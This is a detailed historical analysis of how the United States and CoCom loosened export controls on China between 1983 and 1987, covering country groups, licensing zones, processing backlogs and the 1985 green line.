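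Unlike exports to the other members of Group V, exports to China were still subject to review by the Secretary of Defense. American law entitled the Secretary to review exports to any country for which the United States controlled exports on national security grounds, and China remained one. The science office had considered ending the review by controlling exports to China on foreign policy grounds instead, which would have removed Defense's statutory veto. It expected this to be the hardest option to persuade Congress to accept, and the administration kept the security controls.

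Under the new regulation, officials could delay or refuse exports that would contribute directly and significantly to the four mission areas, or to air superiority and power projection. Yet it also allowed sales to military users, and sales that might contribute to Chinese military development. Lee argues that the main test was now whether China might pass an item to a hostile country, rather than whether the item would strengthen China's own forces. This overstates the change, because the list of sensitive uses concerned China's own forces.

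The regulation also made many smaller exceptions for China. For many strategic goods, China did not get the $1,000 allowance for small shipments that other Group V countries had. Unlike most countries in the group, it could not receive goods under a distribution licence, which covered a year's shipments to an approved foreign distributor. China also lost access to a licence for repeated shipments that remained available for the Soviet bloc, although Lee thinks exporters could probably send the same goods to China without applying.

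China's premier, Zhao Ziyang, had foreseen something like this in May 1983, when he told the visiting Baldrige that China did not want to be "a small 'P'" within "a big 'V'". Baldrige's under secretary reminded him of the remark on 10 November, in the Commerce Department's *Technology Transfer Policy Towards the People's Republic of China* (1983). The under secretary had argued that it was risky to change China's category before Washington could be sure of delivering what the change promised. Almost every licence for China still needed CoCom's approval, which could take 60 to 90 days or longer, and the allies had not yet accepted the new policy.

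### The same computer in Groups Y, P and V

The table shows how the changes would have affected a hypothetical American company trying to sell a Chinese civilian buyer a medium-sized mainframe that processed 100 million bits per second. It starts with Nixon's computer rules of 1974.

| Group | What the exporter filed | Who reviewed it | Presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y, 1974–80 | Application for a validated licence, naming the buyer and the use | Commerce, Defense and other agencies, then CoCom | No sale unless the use was demonstrably peaceful and the guidelines or a precedent clearly allowed it |
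| P, 1980–83 | The same | The same | On paper, approval unless officials found a reason to refuse; in practice, uncertain |
| V, from November 1983 | The same | Commerce alone in Washington, then CoCom | Routine approval |

Exporters filed the same kind of application throughout. China's move from Group Y to Group P changed the presumption that reviewers applied, but the reviewers stayed the same. Nixon had set the threshold for case-by-case review at 32 million bits per second, and Nimmo reports that machines at that speed still faced a long interagency review just before the rules of November 1983. Neither Group P nor the two-times rule seems to have changed that threshold.

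The 1983 rules raised the limit to 155 million bits per second for most medium-sized mainframes and cut the number of technical parameters from 14 to five. A machine below the new limit fell in the green zone, the lowest of three technical levels, where Commerce could approve it without consulting Defense. This could save the exporter time, because the 1979 Act gave Commerce up to 90 days to decide a case on its own and up to 150 days if it referred the case to other agencies.

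This improvement for the exporter came more from the new technical limits than from China's move to Group V. Baldrige had offered the White House an option that kept China in Group P but treated it much like a non-communist country for many dual-use goods, and Wolfowitz had noted that a 75 per cent limit would work with either group. The move also did not give China the same terms as India. An exporter with an Indian customer did not need CoCom's approval, and officials would have judged the machine on two parameters.

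### Changing a country's rank by regulation

The executive branch made each of these moves without a treaty or a vote in Congress. Congress had set broad aims in the export control laws and left the details to the administration, so the Commerce Department could move China to another group by publishing an amendment to its regulations. CoCom's members had a say over individual sales but not over which group the United States put China in. The two-times rule was even less formal, since it rested on a secret presidential directive.

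The underlying law had lapsed when the administration moved China to Group V. Nimmo records that the Export Administration Act expired on 14 October 1983 because Congress could not agree on a replacement, and that the administration kept the regulations in force under emergency powers. Congress was still arguing about how to balance security and trade when the administration decided the matter in China's case.

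Reagan changed China's export group in 1983 without asking Congress for a vote, but the administration had to move much more slowly when a change required amending a statute. In June 1981 Reagan decided to seek changes to laws that still grouped China with the Soviet bloc, including one that barred foreign aid to communist countries. Proposals to let the president waive that ban failed in 1982, 1983 and 1984, according to the Congressional Research Service. China got its waiver only in December 1985, after Congress had amended the law.

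Because the United States could easily move China to another group, it could also easily reverse the move. The White House science office counted this in favour of Group V, arguing that by keeping the security and CoCom controls, the United States could "tighten the screws later if needed". A later administration could also change China's group letter, and by 1996 China was in a restricted Group D under a new set of regulations.

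## How the three licensing zones worked

By April 1983 the agencies that reviewed exports to China had spent four months considering what should replace the two-times rule. Although they had fought over individual computers, they agreed on the broad limits of a new policy. Paul Wolfowitz noted in a State Department memorandum of 28 April that no agency wanted to tighten controls, and that none wanted to treat China exactly like other countries outside the Soviet bloc, because of the "unique character" of its military capabilities. The agencies still had to settle how far to loosen controls and who would decide difficult cases.

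### The bargain of spring 1983

Wolfowitz described three packages that had some support. The most cautious kept the existing technical limits and tried to make officials apply them faster. The most generous adopted Baldrige's 75 per cent benchmark. Above it, officials would look for major risks only in goods useful for the four special mission areas that Reagan had named in 1981. They would treat other goods as if they were going to any friendly, non-allied country.

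The zones came from the middle package, under which an interagency committee would set two technical limits. China would get the same treatment as other friendly, non-allied countries for technology below the lower limit, the green line. Officials would normally refuse licences for technology above the upper limit, the red line. Between the two, they would decide case by case and lean towards approval, unless a sale would "substantially and directly" help China in one of the four mission areas and also pose a credible, major risk to American security. This test addressed Baldrige's complaint about the 1982 guidance by assessing the size of the contribution separately from the size of the risk.

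Defense had a legal right to review exports to China, so Commerce could decide simple cases alone only if Defense delegated the authority to it. Under the proposed package, Defense would do this for everything below the green line. In return, Defense would keep its say over more advanced goods and get a list of items that officials would refuse by default.

Wolfowitz also attached suggestions for running the system better. He proposed that officials should not normally send an application back to an exporter more than once for redrafting, and that they should meet the exporter's engineers instead of relying on letters. He also wanted Commerce to publish guidance within three months for every item on the control list, giving both the green line and the red line, and to update it every year. But in November the government published green limits for only a small range of goods and kept the red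 list secret.

### Green, intermediate and red

The table sets out the system that the administration announced in November 1983.

| Zone | Goods | Who reviewed the application | Presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Those with minimal risk to national security | Commerce alone | Routine approval |
| Intermediate | Very high technology | Commerce, Defense and other agencies, case by case | Approval, unless the sale posed a clear threat to American security |
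| Red | The most advanced technology, with direct uses in advanced military systems | The same agencies | Strong presumption of refusal |

The new presumptions also shifted the burden of proof, which Nimmo called "extremely significant". Previously, officials could approve an export to China only if a precedent or guideline clearly allowed it. Now those who opposed a sale had to show why it was dangerous. The Carter administration had tried a similar change in 1980, but it had little effect because the same cautious officials kept reviewing the applications. The zones addressed that problem for green goods by removing most of the reviewers from the process. For intermediate goods, the effect of the new presumption still depended on how willingly Defense applied it.

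Officials described the red zone as technology that the United States would not usually share even with its closest allies. If they meant this literally, the red zone must have been small and had little to do with China in particular. Almost every serious disagreement about China would then fall in the intermediate zone, which was the least defined of the three. The administration announced the system before specifying which goods that zone covered, and promised the details for 1984.

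The first green limits covered seven product areas that the administration considered most important to China's modernisation: computers, computerised instruments, microcircuits, electronic instruments, recording equipment, machinery for making semiconductors, and oscilloscopes, which display electrical signals. The green zone included most medium-sized mainframes, up to the new limit of 155 million bits per second, and almost all the 16-bit microcomputers then on the market. Under the old policy, officials had usually refused to license these microcomputers after a long review.

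The change was also large for oscilloscopes. Charts filed with Keyworth's December 1982 letter show that the two-times rule had given China the same benchmark as the Soviet Union for these instruments. Officials could make exceptions up to 250 megahertz, but had reason to stop there because faster models were widely used in nuclear development.

These limits were easier to use than the two-times rule because they were based on what a product could do rather than on what the Soviet Union had bought in 1979. But they could go out of date just as quickly, so the administration planned to have a senior group led by the National Security Council review the zones every quarter. The group was to include the CIA and the Departments of State, Defense, Commerce, Energy and the Treasury.

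In December 1985, after CoCom had agreed on a green line of its own, Washington published the biggest revision, which had taken two years. It extended the green zone from seven categories of the control list to 27. According to the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which studied the system for Congress in 1987, critics thought the new rules merely formalized what officials had been approving since 1983.

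### Military missions and the spectrum analyser

Officials could still block a sale that would directly and significantly help China in any of six military missions: nuclear weapons and their delivery, electronic warfare, anti-submarine warfare, intelligence gathering, air superiority and power projection, which means the ability to use force far from home. Licensing officers had to apply this list to individual products, which was difficult because each mission depended on many technologies. A contractor working for OTA sorted the technologies used in anti-submarine warfare into four groups:

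- Some were critical and not commercially available, such as quiet machinery and weapon guidance.
- Some were critical, but a navy could get a useful capability from simpler versions. Microelectronics and spectrum analysers were in this group.
- Some were critical but so widely sold that controls would be futile, such as the design of minicomputers.
- Others were not yet critical but might become so.

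OTA thought that technologies useful only against submarines clearly belonged in something like a red zone, and that controlling technologies anybody could buy was pointless. The hard decisions were about the technologies in between.

The green zone's technical limits could be hard to apply to products such as spectrum analysers, which break a signal into its component frequencies. Factories use them to study vibration in machinery, and sonar operators can use them to identify a submarine from the noise of its engines and hull. An analyser qualified for the green zone if it took at least 50 milliseconds to calculate 512 lines of a spectrum. Hewlett-Packard's model 3561A took about 170 milliseconds, well within the limit, yet Commerce had recently been handling applications for it as if it were too fast. The company's 3562A could calculate 2,048 lines in 50 milliseconds, about four times the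 speed allowed in the green zone.

China could still obtain analysers faster than the limit in the regulations. Commerce had obtained approval for analysers that calculated 512 lines in four milliseconds, and OTA treated this speed as the red line in practice, at least for the time being. The intermediate zone for this instrument therefore covered a more than twelvefold range of speeds. The regulations gave only the lower limit of that range, so exporters had to discover the upper one.

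Raising the green limit was a political decision as well as a technical one because it could affect Taiwan's security. OTA reported the view that a moderate change, perhaps from 50 milliseconds to 20, would not help China enough to interfere with American submarines. Newer Soviet submarines were presumably quiet enough to be safe as well. But Taiwan had several older submarines that might be vulnerable if China tried to take the island by force.

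Even when officials approved every sale, Washington also learned from case-by-case review roughly how many analysers China had and where they were, which limited the number that China could divert to its navy. One sophisticated model had gone to a hospital run by the Chinese army. If such models moved into the green zone, Chinese buyers might acquire many more of them with less scrutiny.

The zones were poorly suited to judging the combined effect of many sales. A reviewer asked whether one shipment would make a significant difference, and for a military as weak as China's the answer was usually no. OTA warned that many routine exports could together markedly improve China's ability to perform one military mission without anyone in Washington having decided that this was desirable. It thought officials should periodically assess each mission area as well as review individual licences.

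### More approvals, and a long queue

Approvals rose quickly at first. Lee reports that Commerce approved 1,163 applications to export technology to China in the first quarter of 1984, up from 555 in the same quarter of 1983, and credits the new regulation. Rising demand probably explains part of the increase. Applications for China grew from 4,300 in 1983 to 10,200 in 1985, so approvals could have doubled over that period even if officials had been no more lenient.

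The share of applications that succeeded is a better guide. The table uses OTA's figures for cases that officials closed in two particular months.

| Outcome | China, January 1985 | All destinations, January 1985 | China, December 1986 | All destinations, December 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 70.4% | 83.1% | 89.3% | 93.9% |
| Refused | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Returned without action | 29.5% | 17.2% | 9.5% | 5.7% |

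China's approval rate rose close to the rate for the rest of the world because officials sent back fewer applications undecided, which they normally did when they wanted more information. Refusals were very rare in both months and slightly more common in the second. OTA credited the fall in returned applications to Commerce's efforts to work with exporters instead of sending back their paperwork. Critics suspected that officials sometimes returned applications to delay or refuse a sale without saying so. If the critics were right, the true refusal rate in early 1985 was well above 0.1 per cent, though the figures do not show by how much.

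The approval rate also leaves out applications that were still pending. In December 1986 officials closed 411 China cases, while about 1,300 remained open, 524 of them past the legal time limit. By then the limit was 60 days for cases that Commerce handled alone and 120 days for cases it referred to other agencies, with more time allowed if a referred case also went to CoCom. Commerce had referred 461 of the 524 overdue cases.

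Average processing times improved, but unevenly. Officials took an average of 83 days to close a China case in January 1985, 94 days that June, 60 days in June 1986 and 77 days in December 1986. By April 1987 the average had fallen to 57 days. Referred cases took far longer. They averaged 152 days in June 1986, longer than for any other part of the world. The average rose to more than 200 days that December and was still more than 175 days in early 1987.

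Few applicants therefore waited close to the overall average time. In the first quarter of 1987, Commerce handled 78 per cent of closed China cases on its own. If the rest took about 175 days and the average for all cases was 57, the green-zone cases must have averaged a little over three weeks. This rough estimate fits OTA's statement that Commerce could complete a green-zone review in a few weeks. A company could wait half a year for an answer on a computer slightly better than the mid-range models that Commerce reviewed fairly quickly.

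Even among referred cases, the share that overran the legal limit fell from about 70 per cent of those closed in the first quarter of 1985 to about 30 per cent of those closed in the last quarter of 1986. The wider green zone may have contributed, but there were other possible reasons. Commerce had a special China team for part of 1985, and it had computerised much of its work on exports to Western countries, which freed staff for harder cases. It was also closing fewer China cases each month than in early 1985.

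The forecast that 75 per cent of applications would fall in the green zone was about right. Commerce handled 70 per cent of closed China cases without referring them in the first quarter of 1985. The share was still 70 per cent in the last quarter of 1986, even though the green zone had grown from seven categories to 27, and it rose to 78 per cent in the following quarter. Exporters may have responded to the higher limits by applying to sell more advanced goods, which would have kept the share of difficult cases roughly constant.

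### Commerce and Defense

Exporters generally blamed the Defense Department for the delays, complaining that it dominated the system and interpreted the rules rigidly. Its processing times did not obviously support this. Defense averaged 25 days per China case in the last quarter of 1986 and 31 days in the first quarter of 1987. When OTA examined 536 overdue China cases in January 1987, only a handful were at Defense.

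That count is misleading, because Defense had already reviewed 430 of the 536 cases. Defense could quickly return a file to Commerce with a recommendation to refuse or a request for more information, and the time that followed counted as Commerce's. Commerce sent many of the cases back to Defense, some as many as four times.

OTA's account of who caused the delay is hard to follow. It reports that about half of the 430 cases had been under Defense review for more than 300 days, but also that Defense reviews generally did not account for most of the processing time. The 300 days may be counted from when a case first reached Defense, including periods when it was back at Commerce. Intelligence agencies also added to the delay. They reviewed 237 of the overdue cases, and these reviews generally took a month or more.

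If the departments could not agree on a case, it was supposed to go to the Operating Committee, a group of officials from the main agencies, and then if necessary up through more senior officials to the cabinet and the president. But the committee formally reviewed only a few cases, and the Secretaries of Commerce and Defense seldom handled any.

Cases could remain open even after the Operating Committee ruled on them. The 20 oldest cases had been in the system for 700 to 1,169 days, and 19 of them had gone to the committee, which had made a determination in 12. Those 12 then went to Defense, which made recommendations on most of them and returned those to Commerce, where they continued to wait. By January 1987, 134 China cases were more than a year old.

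In 1983 the administration moved the burden of proof to those who wanted to refuse a sale, but nobody had to justify leaving one undecided. Commerce could have taken more disputes to the cabinet, and Defense could have sent its objections to the president, as the law provided. Either step would have taken political effort over a single export licence, while delay did the departments little harm and left the exporter with most of the loss.

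The Commerce and Defense departments disagreed about what the rules were. Commerce officials told OTA that a red zone existed in practice. Defense staff denied it and said they considered every case above the green zone on its merits. Exporters claimed that Defense had approved 16-bit microcomputers for China, then refused them, then approved them again. Defense officials called such examples inaccurate and suggested that any refusals were unrelated to the level of technology.

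OTA could not fully establish who was right. But the administration had said in 1983 that Commerce would routinely approve almost all 16-bit microcomputers, so Defense should seldom have seen an application for one. Perhaps some machines exceeded other technical limits, or officials were worried about particular buyers. Either way, a company that relied on the 1983 announcement could have been badly surprised.

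Defense had good reasons to want to stay involved. Some critics doubted that Commerce's green-zone reviews included adequate technical analysis. Commerce had trouble keeping people who could do that analysis, losing some of its best young staff to industry and to Defense, and it could not fill all its vacancies. Supporters of the interagency system argued that departments with different views checked one another.

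OTA set out several ways to break the deadlock. Congress could let Commerce approve an application unless Defense formally appealed to the president, or it could limit Defense to giving advice. It could also require automatic approval after six months, unless the Secretary of Commerce explained to the exporter in writing why the case needed longer. The National Academy of Sciences preferred to give the National Security Council a bigger role in settling disputes.

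OTA thought strengthening Commerce would be more direct. The first option seems the best of these. It would have let Defense keep its power to stop a dangerous sale but required the department to use that power openly. Automatic approval would have been faster, but some bad sales might have gone through because time had run out.

### Exporters who tested the limits

By 1987 the intermediate and red zones had largely disappeared, and OTA wrote of them as features of past controls. The green zone had become clearer after December 1985, but nothing above it was prohibited outright. Exporters could judge what officials were likely to refuse only from the list of military missions, and they usually had to apply to find out more.

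Applying also cost little for a company that already had the staff to do it. Exporters faced no penalty for submitting several applications to sell similar equipment to different Chinese buyers, or for leaving a licence unused. An approval was valuable in itself, because the company could cite it when it next wanted to sell something comparable. Several companies might also apply for licences while competing for the same Chinese order. OTA thought this behaviour helped to explain why the value of approved licences exceeded the value of American firms' actual shipments.

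A few large companies did much of the testing. In OTA's two samples, from August 1986 and January 1987, one company accounted for more than 15 per cent of the China cases that had been waiting over 60 days. The applications were concentrated in a few product categories, and computers made up 207 of the roughly 800 such cases in January. Few smaller firms had the time and money to work through the licensing system. Many exporters relied on middlemen and Washington consultants, whose business depended partly on the rules being hard to understand.

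Officials were often poorly informed too. Commerce, Defense and State each had their own database and criteria. State handled applications submitted by other CoCom members but could not readily look up American cases involving similar equipment. Officials often approved an export with conditions, then disagreed over whether the approval set a precedent or was a single exception. This gave exporters another reason to reapply, which lengthened the queue for everyone.

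### Whether to publish a red zone

Publishing a red zone would have dealt with this problem most directly. Exporters and Chinese buyers would have known which sales were hopeless, and fewer would have attempted them. Reviewers could have concentrated on the few items with real military importance, a goal almost everyone in the debate claimed to share. OTA also warned that if the upper limit stayed vague, officials unsure what to refuse might slow their review of everything above the green zone.

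The list was secret for diplomatic reasons. Washington called China a friendly country, and the Chinese might have taken offence at an official list of things they could not buy. Secrecy did not prevent refusals, but it let both governments treat each one as a separate event.

A published list would also have needed constant revision as technology and relations with China changed. The government had a poor record of removing items from its lists. It was supposed to drop controls on goods that were easy to buy from other countries, but officials had made only a handful of the findings that would allow this. A red zone that was reasonable in 1987 could have become a ban on ordinary equipment a few years later.

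Some officials and exporters doubted that anyone could define a red zone by technology alone. The danger of a powerful computer also depended on who had it, what they used it for and who supervised it. American companies had leased such machines to China for seismic work, under conditions that officials set for each case. A strict upper limit on computing power might have ruled out those leases, even though they were probably less risky than a weaker machine that nobody supervised. This was the best argument against a rigid red zone, but it was weaker against a published presumption of refusal, which would still have let officials make exceptions.

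As a compromise, OTA proposed that Commerce, Defense and State define a red zone more carefully for internal government use, and that Commerce issue regular summaries of important decisions with the names of companies and buyers removed. The summaries would have given smaller exporters some of the knowledge that large ones gained by filing applications. The internal list was less certain to help, because the government had drawn up a classified red list in 1983 and Commerce and Defense still disagreed four years later about whether a red zone existed. A new list would have helped only if both departments accepted it and someone with authority over them settled the cases it did not cover.

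## How CoCom came to accept a preference for China

The United States could put China in any of its own country groups, but CoCom had no matching groups, and any member could still veto an American sale of a listed computer. The United States could likewise veto Japanese and German sales. For its preference for China to take effect, it had to persuade its allies to adopt a similar preference, which took until the end of 1985.

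### The proposal of March 1980

Gong reports that Belgium had already informally suggested a preference for China in CoCom by the time the US National Security Council discussed one in August 1979. The State Department found two precedents. In 1957 CoCom had adopted a special procedure for exceptions to the industrial list for Poland, and in 1978 the United States had proposed the same for Romania.

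Secretary of State Vance told President Carter in late December 1979 that such a procedure, which would keep CoCom's existing rules and case-by-case review, would suit China. He advised raising it with the allies in February 1980, after Congress had approved the new trade agreement with China and the SALT II arms treaty with the Soviet Union. He may have wanted the treaty approved before doing something Moscow would resent. Congress never approved the treaty, and in March the United States proposed a "Special China Procedure" to CoCom as a response to the invasion of Afghanistan.

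Members discussed the proposal in April and May. Norway and the Netherlands endorsed it at the meeting on 15 April. France wanted more discussion, and asked the United States to approve three French sales to China that American reservations had held up in the committee. The French apparently saw that Washington needed their support and tried to get something in return. They later agreed to favourable treatment and recommended that it cover technology as well as equipment. Including technology would have been a larger concession than allowing equipment sales alone, because China could then have learned to make the machines itself instead of depending on the seller.

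Japan was more cautious. It stressed the risk that technology would spread and wanted members to examine the safeguards on each exception carefully. In December 1979 its diplomats had already complained that countries like the United States and Britain put diplomatic goals ahead of CoCom's procedures, though they had decided to "calmly accept" a preference for China while appealing to members to follow the rules.

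Denmark, Portugal and the Netherlands insisted that no other destination should get the same treatment as China. They presumably expected other communist countries to ask for it, and had some reason to, given the precedents of Poland and Romania.

Gong concludes that CoCom's members reached a consensus in 1980 on favouring China. That seems right as a description of their attitude, but the consensus changed little about how they handled sales. A government still had to request an exception for each sale, and any other member could block it. Members had agreed to view requests for China more favourably, but they could still disagree about a particular computer.

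### The Hitachi M-180 and the IBM 3033

The United States and Japan soon had such a disagreement over Japan's wish to sell China the Hitachi M-180, a large mainframe about as advanced as the American IBM 3033. The two governments negotiated over export controls for two years. The M-180 was probably the Hitachi computer that a Chinese official asked about at the State Department in June 1981.

The two governments settled the matter in May 1982 by approving both machines. Gong cites a headline in the Japanese newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* that described the two countries as lifting their restrictions mutually. This looks like a swap, since each government could veto the other's sale and neither had much reason to let a foreign company win Chinese customers while its own had to wait.

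The settlement is hard to reconcile with Reagan's instructions. According to Gong, both computers were sophisticated enough to help China develop nuclear weapons, one of the four areas Reagan had told officials to protect in 1981. Conditions on how China used the machines might have reduced the risk, but commercial rivalry probably also pushed towards approval.

Such disputes were likely to become more common. Computers made up 22 per cent of the American licences for China that officials processed in 1979, and their share nearly doubled in the next two years.

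### The queue in Paris

CoCom considered 825 American cases for China in 1983, according to Nimmo, and officials expected to send it 3,500 in 1984. An internal Commerce Department memorandum gives slightly higher figures, 890 and 4,000. By either count, officials expected the caseload to more than quadruple in a year.

They expected this because they were about to loosen their own rules. Under the new American zones, the Commerce Department planned to clear green-zone applications within ten days, and the higher technical limits would encourage more companies to apply. Officials predicted that high-technology trade with China would be worth $1.5 billion to $2 billion in 1984, up from an estimated $1 billion in 1983 and $350 million in 1982. But nearly all the applications would then go to CoCom in Paris, where a company might wait another three months for an answer.

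The administration proposed to give CoCom more money, staff and telecommunications equipment, and to send a courier three times a week instead of once. It also planned to ask the other members to handle green-zone items quickly. The equipment and couriers would get files to Paris sooner, but would not make governments in Tokyo or Bonn decide faster.

The allies also had a commercial reason to be wary, because the surge in cases would be overwhelmingly American. Over the previous two years, the United States had submitted more requests for China than all the other members combined. American officials assured the allies that the United States would not manipulate the system for commercial advantage. The allies had to trust this assurance while their own officials spent more and more time clearing sales for American companies.

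### Allied doubts in November 1983

The administration said publicly in November 1983 that it had consulted its allies carefully, and Nimmo records that their reaction was apparently favourable. But in a memorandum dated 10 November, the under secretary for international trade warned Commerce Secretary Baldrige that the new China policy was "in danger of foundering" because the allies were not yet ready to accept it.

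More than 400 China cases were already waiting in CoCom. Washington had briefed the allies on its policy in general terms but had not shown them the technical limits it proposed. It had been waiting for China's written assurance not to pass the goods to other countries, which had arrived only that week. The allies were likely to examine computers, telecommunications and microelectronics most closely, and these were the goods China wanted most. The under secretary thought CoCom could become "dysfunctional early in 1984" unless governments intervened at a political level.

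He had been led to believe that the allies were holding back out of commercial self-interest, or because they did not want to antagonise the Soviet Union. Two days earlier in Paris he had put the American idea to an experienced French official who was committed to CoCom. The official gave him four objections:

- Nobody knew whether China would threaten the region or the world in five, ten or fifteen years, and the United States had not explained what it expected.
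- China wanted technology with military uses but presented its requests as civilian. A Chinese vice minister for the electronics industry had recently given the French a list of a few hundred telecommunications items with clear military relevance, while explaining that his ministry had little to do with telecommunications.
- A separate list for China would speed up Chinese cases but could delay all the others. It would also feed European cynicism about American motives, since the United States had over 100 times as many China applications pending as any other member.
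- CoCom had failed to shorten its list for the Soviet Union. It was hard to understand why members should keep a huge list for one communist power while pouring technology into the other, and perhaps much of what the Americans wanted to sell China could safely go to the Soviet Union too.

These were one man's personal views, and the under secretary said only that they might be representative, but the objections were serious. CoCom could meet the third, which was practical, by taking the easy Chinese cases out of the queue. The Americans had no good answer to the first, because they did not know what China would be like in fifteen years either.

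The fourth objection, and the most awkward for Washington, was that a computer too ordinary to matter in Chinese hands might not matter much in Soviet hands either. American officials could reply, as Defense Secretary Brown had in 1979, that China was less able than the Soviet Union to exploit the military uses of what it bought. That was a reasonable argument for somewhat different limits, but it was harder to use in defence of the Soviet list, which ran to about 200,000 items and which the under secretary himself accepted had barely shrunk. Nimmo suggested that some allies might ask for similar leniency on their own sales to the Soviet Union. Denmark, Portugal and the Netherlands had tried to rule out such an extension of leniency in 1980.

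The under secretary proposed that CoCom adopt its own green list or an equivalent. One option, which diplomats called national discretion, was to agree on a level of technology below which each member could decide for itself whether to sell to China. This went well beyond the 1980 procedure, since members would give up their vetoes over a whole range of goods and trust one another to apply the limits honestly.

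### The green line of December 1985

CoCom took another two years to agree. Meanwhile, its members tried procedures between a full veto and national discretion. One was "favorable consideration", which CoCom used in new rules on computers. *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*, a news article from early 1985, reports the Defense Department's view that any member could still stop a sale under this procedure. William Archey of the Commerce Department thought an objection did not carry "the same veto authority per se" as one against an ordinary exception request, and admitted that the position was "somewhat ambiguous".

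CoCom members agreed in December 1985 to ease some controls on exports to China. The Wall Street Journal reported the agreement on 17 December (*Cocom agrees to ease some export to China*, 1985), and the Commerce Department published the American version of the rules ten days later. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that the United States had initiated the change and that the other members seemed to like it.

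The agreement set a green line in 27 categories of goods. A member government could license a sale to China below the line without asking CoCom, but for a sale above it, the government still had to submit an exception request and get every other member's consent.

Some listed goods were simple enough that CoCom asked governments only to notify it of sales to the Soviet bloc or China. The green line was set at a much higher technical level and applied only to China. OTA does not specify whether governments also had to notify CoCom of sales below the green line.

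The 27 categories covered most of the advanced goods that China wanted:

- **Computing and electronics:** computers, software, integrated circuits, recording equipment, oscilloscopes and other measuring instruments.
- **Communications:** telephone switching equipment, radio relays, microwave equipment and the glass blanks from which manufacturers draw optical fibre.
- **Manufacturing:** numerically controlled machines, robots, and equipment for making semiconductors, circuit boards and communication cable.
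- **Other equipment:** lasers, civilian aircraft and helicopters, and devices for detecting objects under water.

These categories accounted for about 97 per cent of the value of all American licences approved for China in 1985 and 92 per cent in 1986. The agreement freed a smaller share of trade than that, because only some of the goods in each category fell below the line. Computers made up about 80 per cent of the value in 1986, and many of the most expensive ones would have been above the line.

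The technology below the line was fairly ordinary by Western standards. A speech in the Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Export Policy and National Security* estimated that export controls covered about $80 billion of American foreign sales in 1985. About 70 per cent of that, or $56 billion, involved technology below the "old" green line for China, apparently the one in force before the December agreement. If the estimate was right, most of these sales involved technology that the United States was already willing to sell to China.

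The agreement also reduced US control over American goods that had already reached an allied country. A company in another CoCom state could now re-export green-zone goods to China under a licence from its own government. By 1987 the green zone had grown again, to 30 categories.

### Different readings of the same rules

Under national discretion, each government interpreted the limits for itself. Some members, including the United States, published regulations based on the agreement, so exporters could compare the technical limits in different countries. OTA found that members had some legitimate leeway and that businesspeople everywhere suspected their foreign competitors of evading the rules. It saw little hard evidence that allied governments were allowing this.

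Above the green line, where exports still required CoCom's consent, the allies often pushed harder for sales to China than the United States did. In December 1986 the *Baltimore Sun* reported that Washington had agreed to a British sale of advanced fibre-optic telecommunications equipment that it had barred American firms from selling on security grounds. Some observers told OTA that requests from other members had also prompted key decisions on telephone switching and seismic equipment. If so, Washington was by then partly following the allies it had spent the early 1980s trying to persuade to accept a preference for China.

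Foreign exporters also complained that the United States had loosened its rules in 1983 without waiting for CoCom. This was true, but the United States kept submitting its China cases to CoCom after 1983, so its companies still faced the committee's review. The early start may still have helped them, because they could prepare sales and get through the American part of the process while the allies were deciding.

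### Caseloads after the agreement

The agreement relieved the committee quickly. The table shows how many American cases for China were pending in CoCom, from OTA's detailed figures.

| Date | American China cases pending in CoCom |
|---|---|
| January 1986 | 267 |
| June 1986 | 153 |
| December 1986 | 116 |
| January 1987 | 143 |
| April 1987 | 187 |

The summary of the same study reports that cases submitted to CoCom fell from 287 in January 1986 to 187 in April 1987. These figures seem to be for pending cases, not submitted ones. There were 187 cases pending that April, and 287 is probably a slip for 267. The summary also leaves out that the backlog fell by 57 per cent during 1986, then grew by about 60 per cent in the next four months.

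New submissions had fallen even faster, from 237 in January 1986 to 64 in August. If these were monthly totals, the August rate came to fewer than 800 cases a year, slightly below the 1983 level. Yet American companies were applying for far more licences for China than in 1983, so the green line had evidently removed a large share of routine cases from the committee's work.

CoCom's decisions on China sped up only briefly. It took an average of 77 days to process a China case in January 1986 and 56 days that June, but 81 days in the first quarter of 1987. The remaining cases were presumably the difficult ones, since governments were now deciding the simple ones alone. In January 1987 CoCom had almost 20 per cent of the American applications for China that were more than 60 days old, but these were worth $218 million, about 27 per cent of the total value.

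China also remained the main source of American cases in the committee, accounting for 187 of the 250 pending in April 1987. OTA thought another backlog might force members to review their China policy again, and suggested that they act before it built up. They could drop items from the controls on China once the technology was no longer state of the art or was widely available there.

### Whether to end CoCom review for China

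A more radical proposal was for CoCom to stop reviewing exports to China. This would have signalled that the West fully accepted China as a trading partner, and helped exporters most with goods above the green line. OTA had concluded that sales of dual-use technology were unlikely to help China's military much in the near term, and it acknowledged that this supported the proposal.

The commercial benefit was less certain. American exporters complained that other CoCom members applied looser controls, but OTA could not confirm this with specific examples in China. It expected the change to help mainly by speeding up the American government's own review, rather than by removing differences between members. This weakens the case for the proposal, because the United States could have sped up much of that review without changing CoCom's rules.

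CoCom also reviewed arms sales. The United States began to consider such sales to China in 1981. It sent CoCom about 80 munitions cases in the first years after that, and another 70 between August 1985 and July 1986. Members could have kept this review and ended the one for dual-use goods, but some might have opposed even that, since they had different views of security in East Asia. CoCom was slow and secretive, but its members used it to work out a common policy on China.

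The strongest consideration was that China might change course. OTA warned that once members ended the review, it would be "awkward to reinstitute". If China moved back towards the Soviet Union, for instance, the United States would have to persuade the other members to restore controls on a market where their companies were by then selling freely, and any one of those governments could refuse.

CoCom's history offers some support for this warning. One ally's defection had been enough to end the first China differential. Members later imposed a second fairly easily because China had never left the system, so they were changing how they treated a country already under review.

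Members never removed China from CoCom's controls, so they could stop raising the green line, or refuse requests to export above it, without having to rebuild those controls. A briefing by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office (1992) noted that China was still benefiting from the green line that year.

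## Conditions on end use and re-export

A government that hesitated to let China buy a computer could still approve the sale on conditions. Every American validated licence was already limited to a "particular shipment to a specific consignee for an identified end use", as Lee explains. Officials could also ask the buyer for an end-user statement naming who would have the machine and describing what they would do with it. They could make the seller keep an employee at the site, restrict who used the computer, or allow a lease but not a sale. They could also demand a promise that the buyer would not re-export the machine to a third country.

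Officials worried that a computer might be used for weapons work in the approved building, moved to a military institute, or re-exported by China. A signed statement could not prevent any of this, but it gave officials a description to check against the computer's actual use and location, and grounds to refuse the next sale if they differed.

The US government had apparently not settled on a procedure when the first large Chinese orders arrived. Nixon ordered further study of safeguards in his March 1974 directive on computers, which the US State Department has published.

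### The Burroughs B-7700 and the Cyber 172

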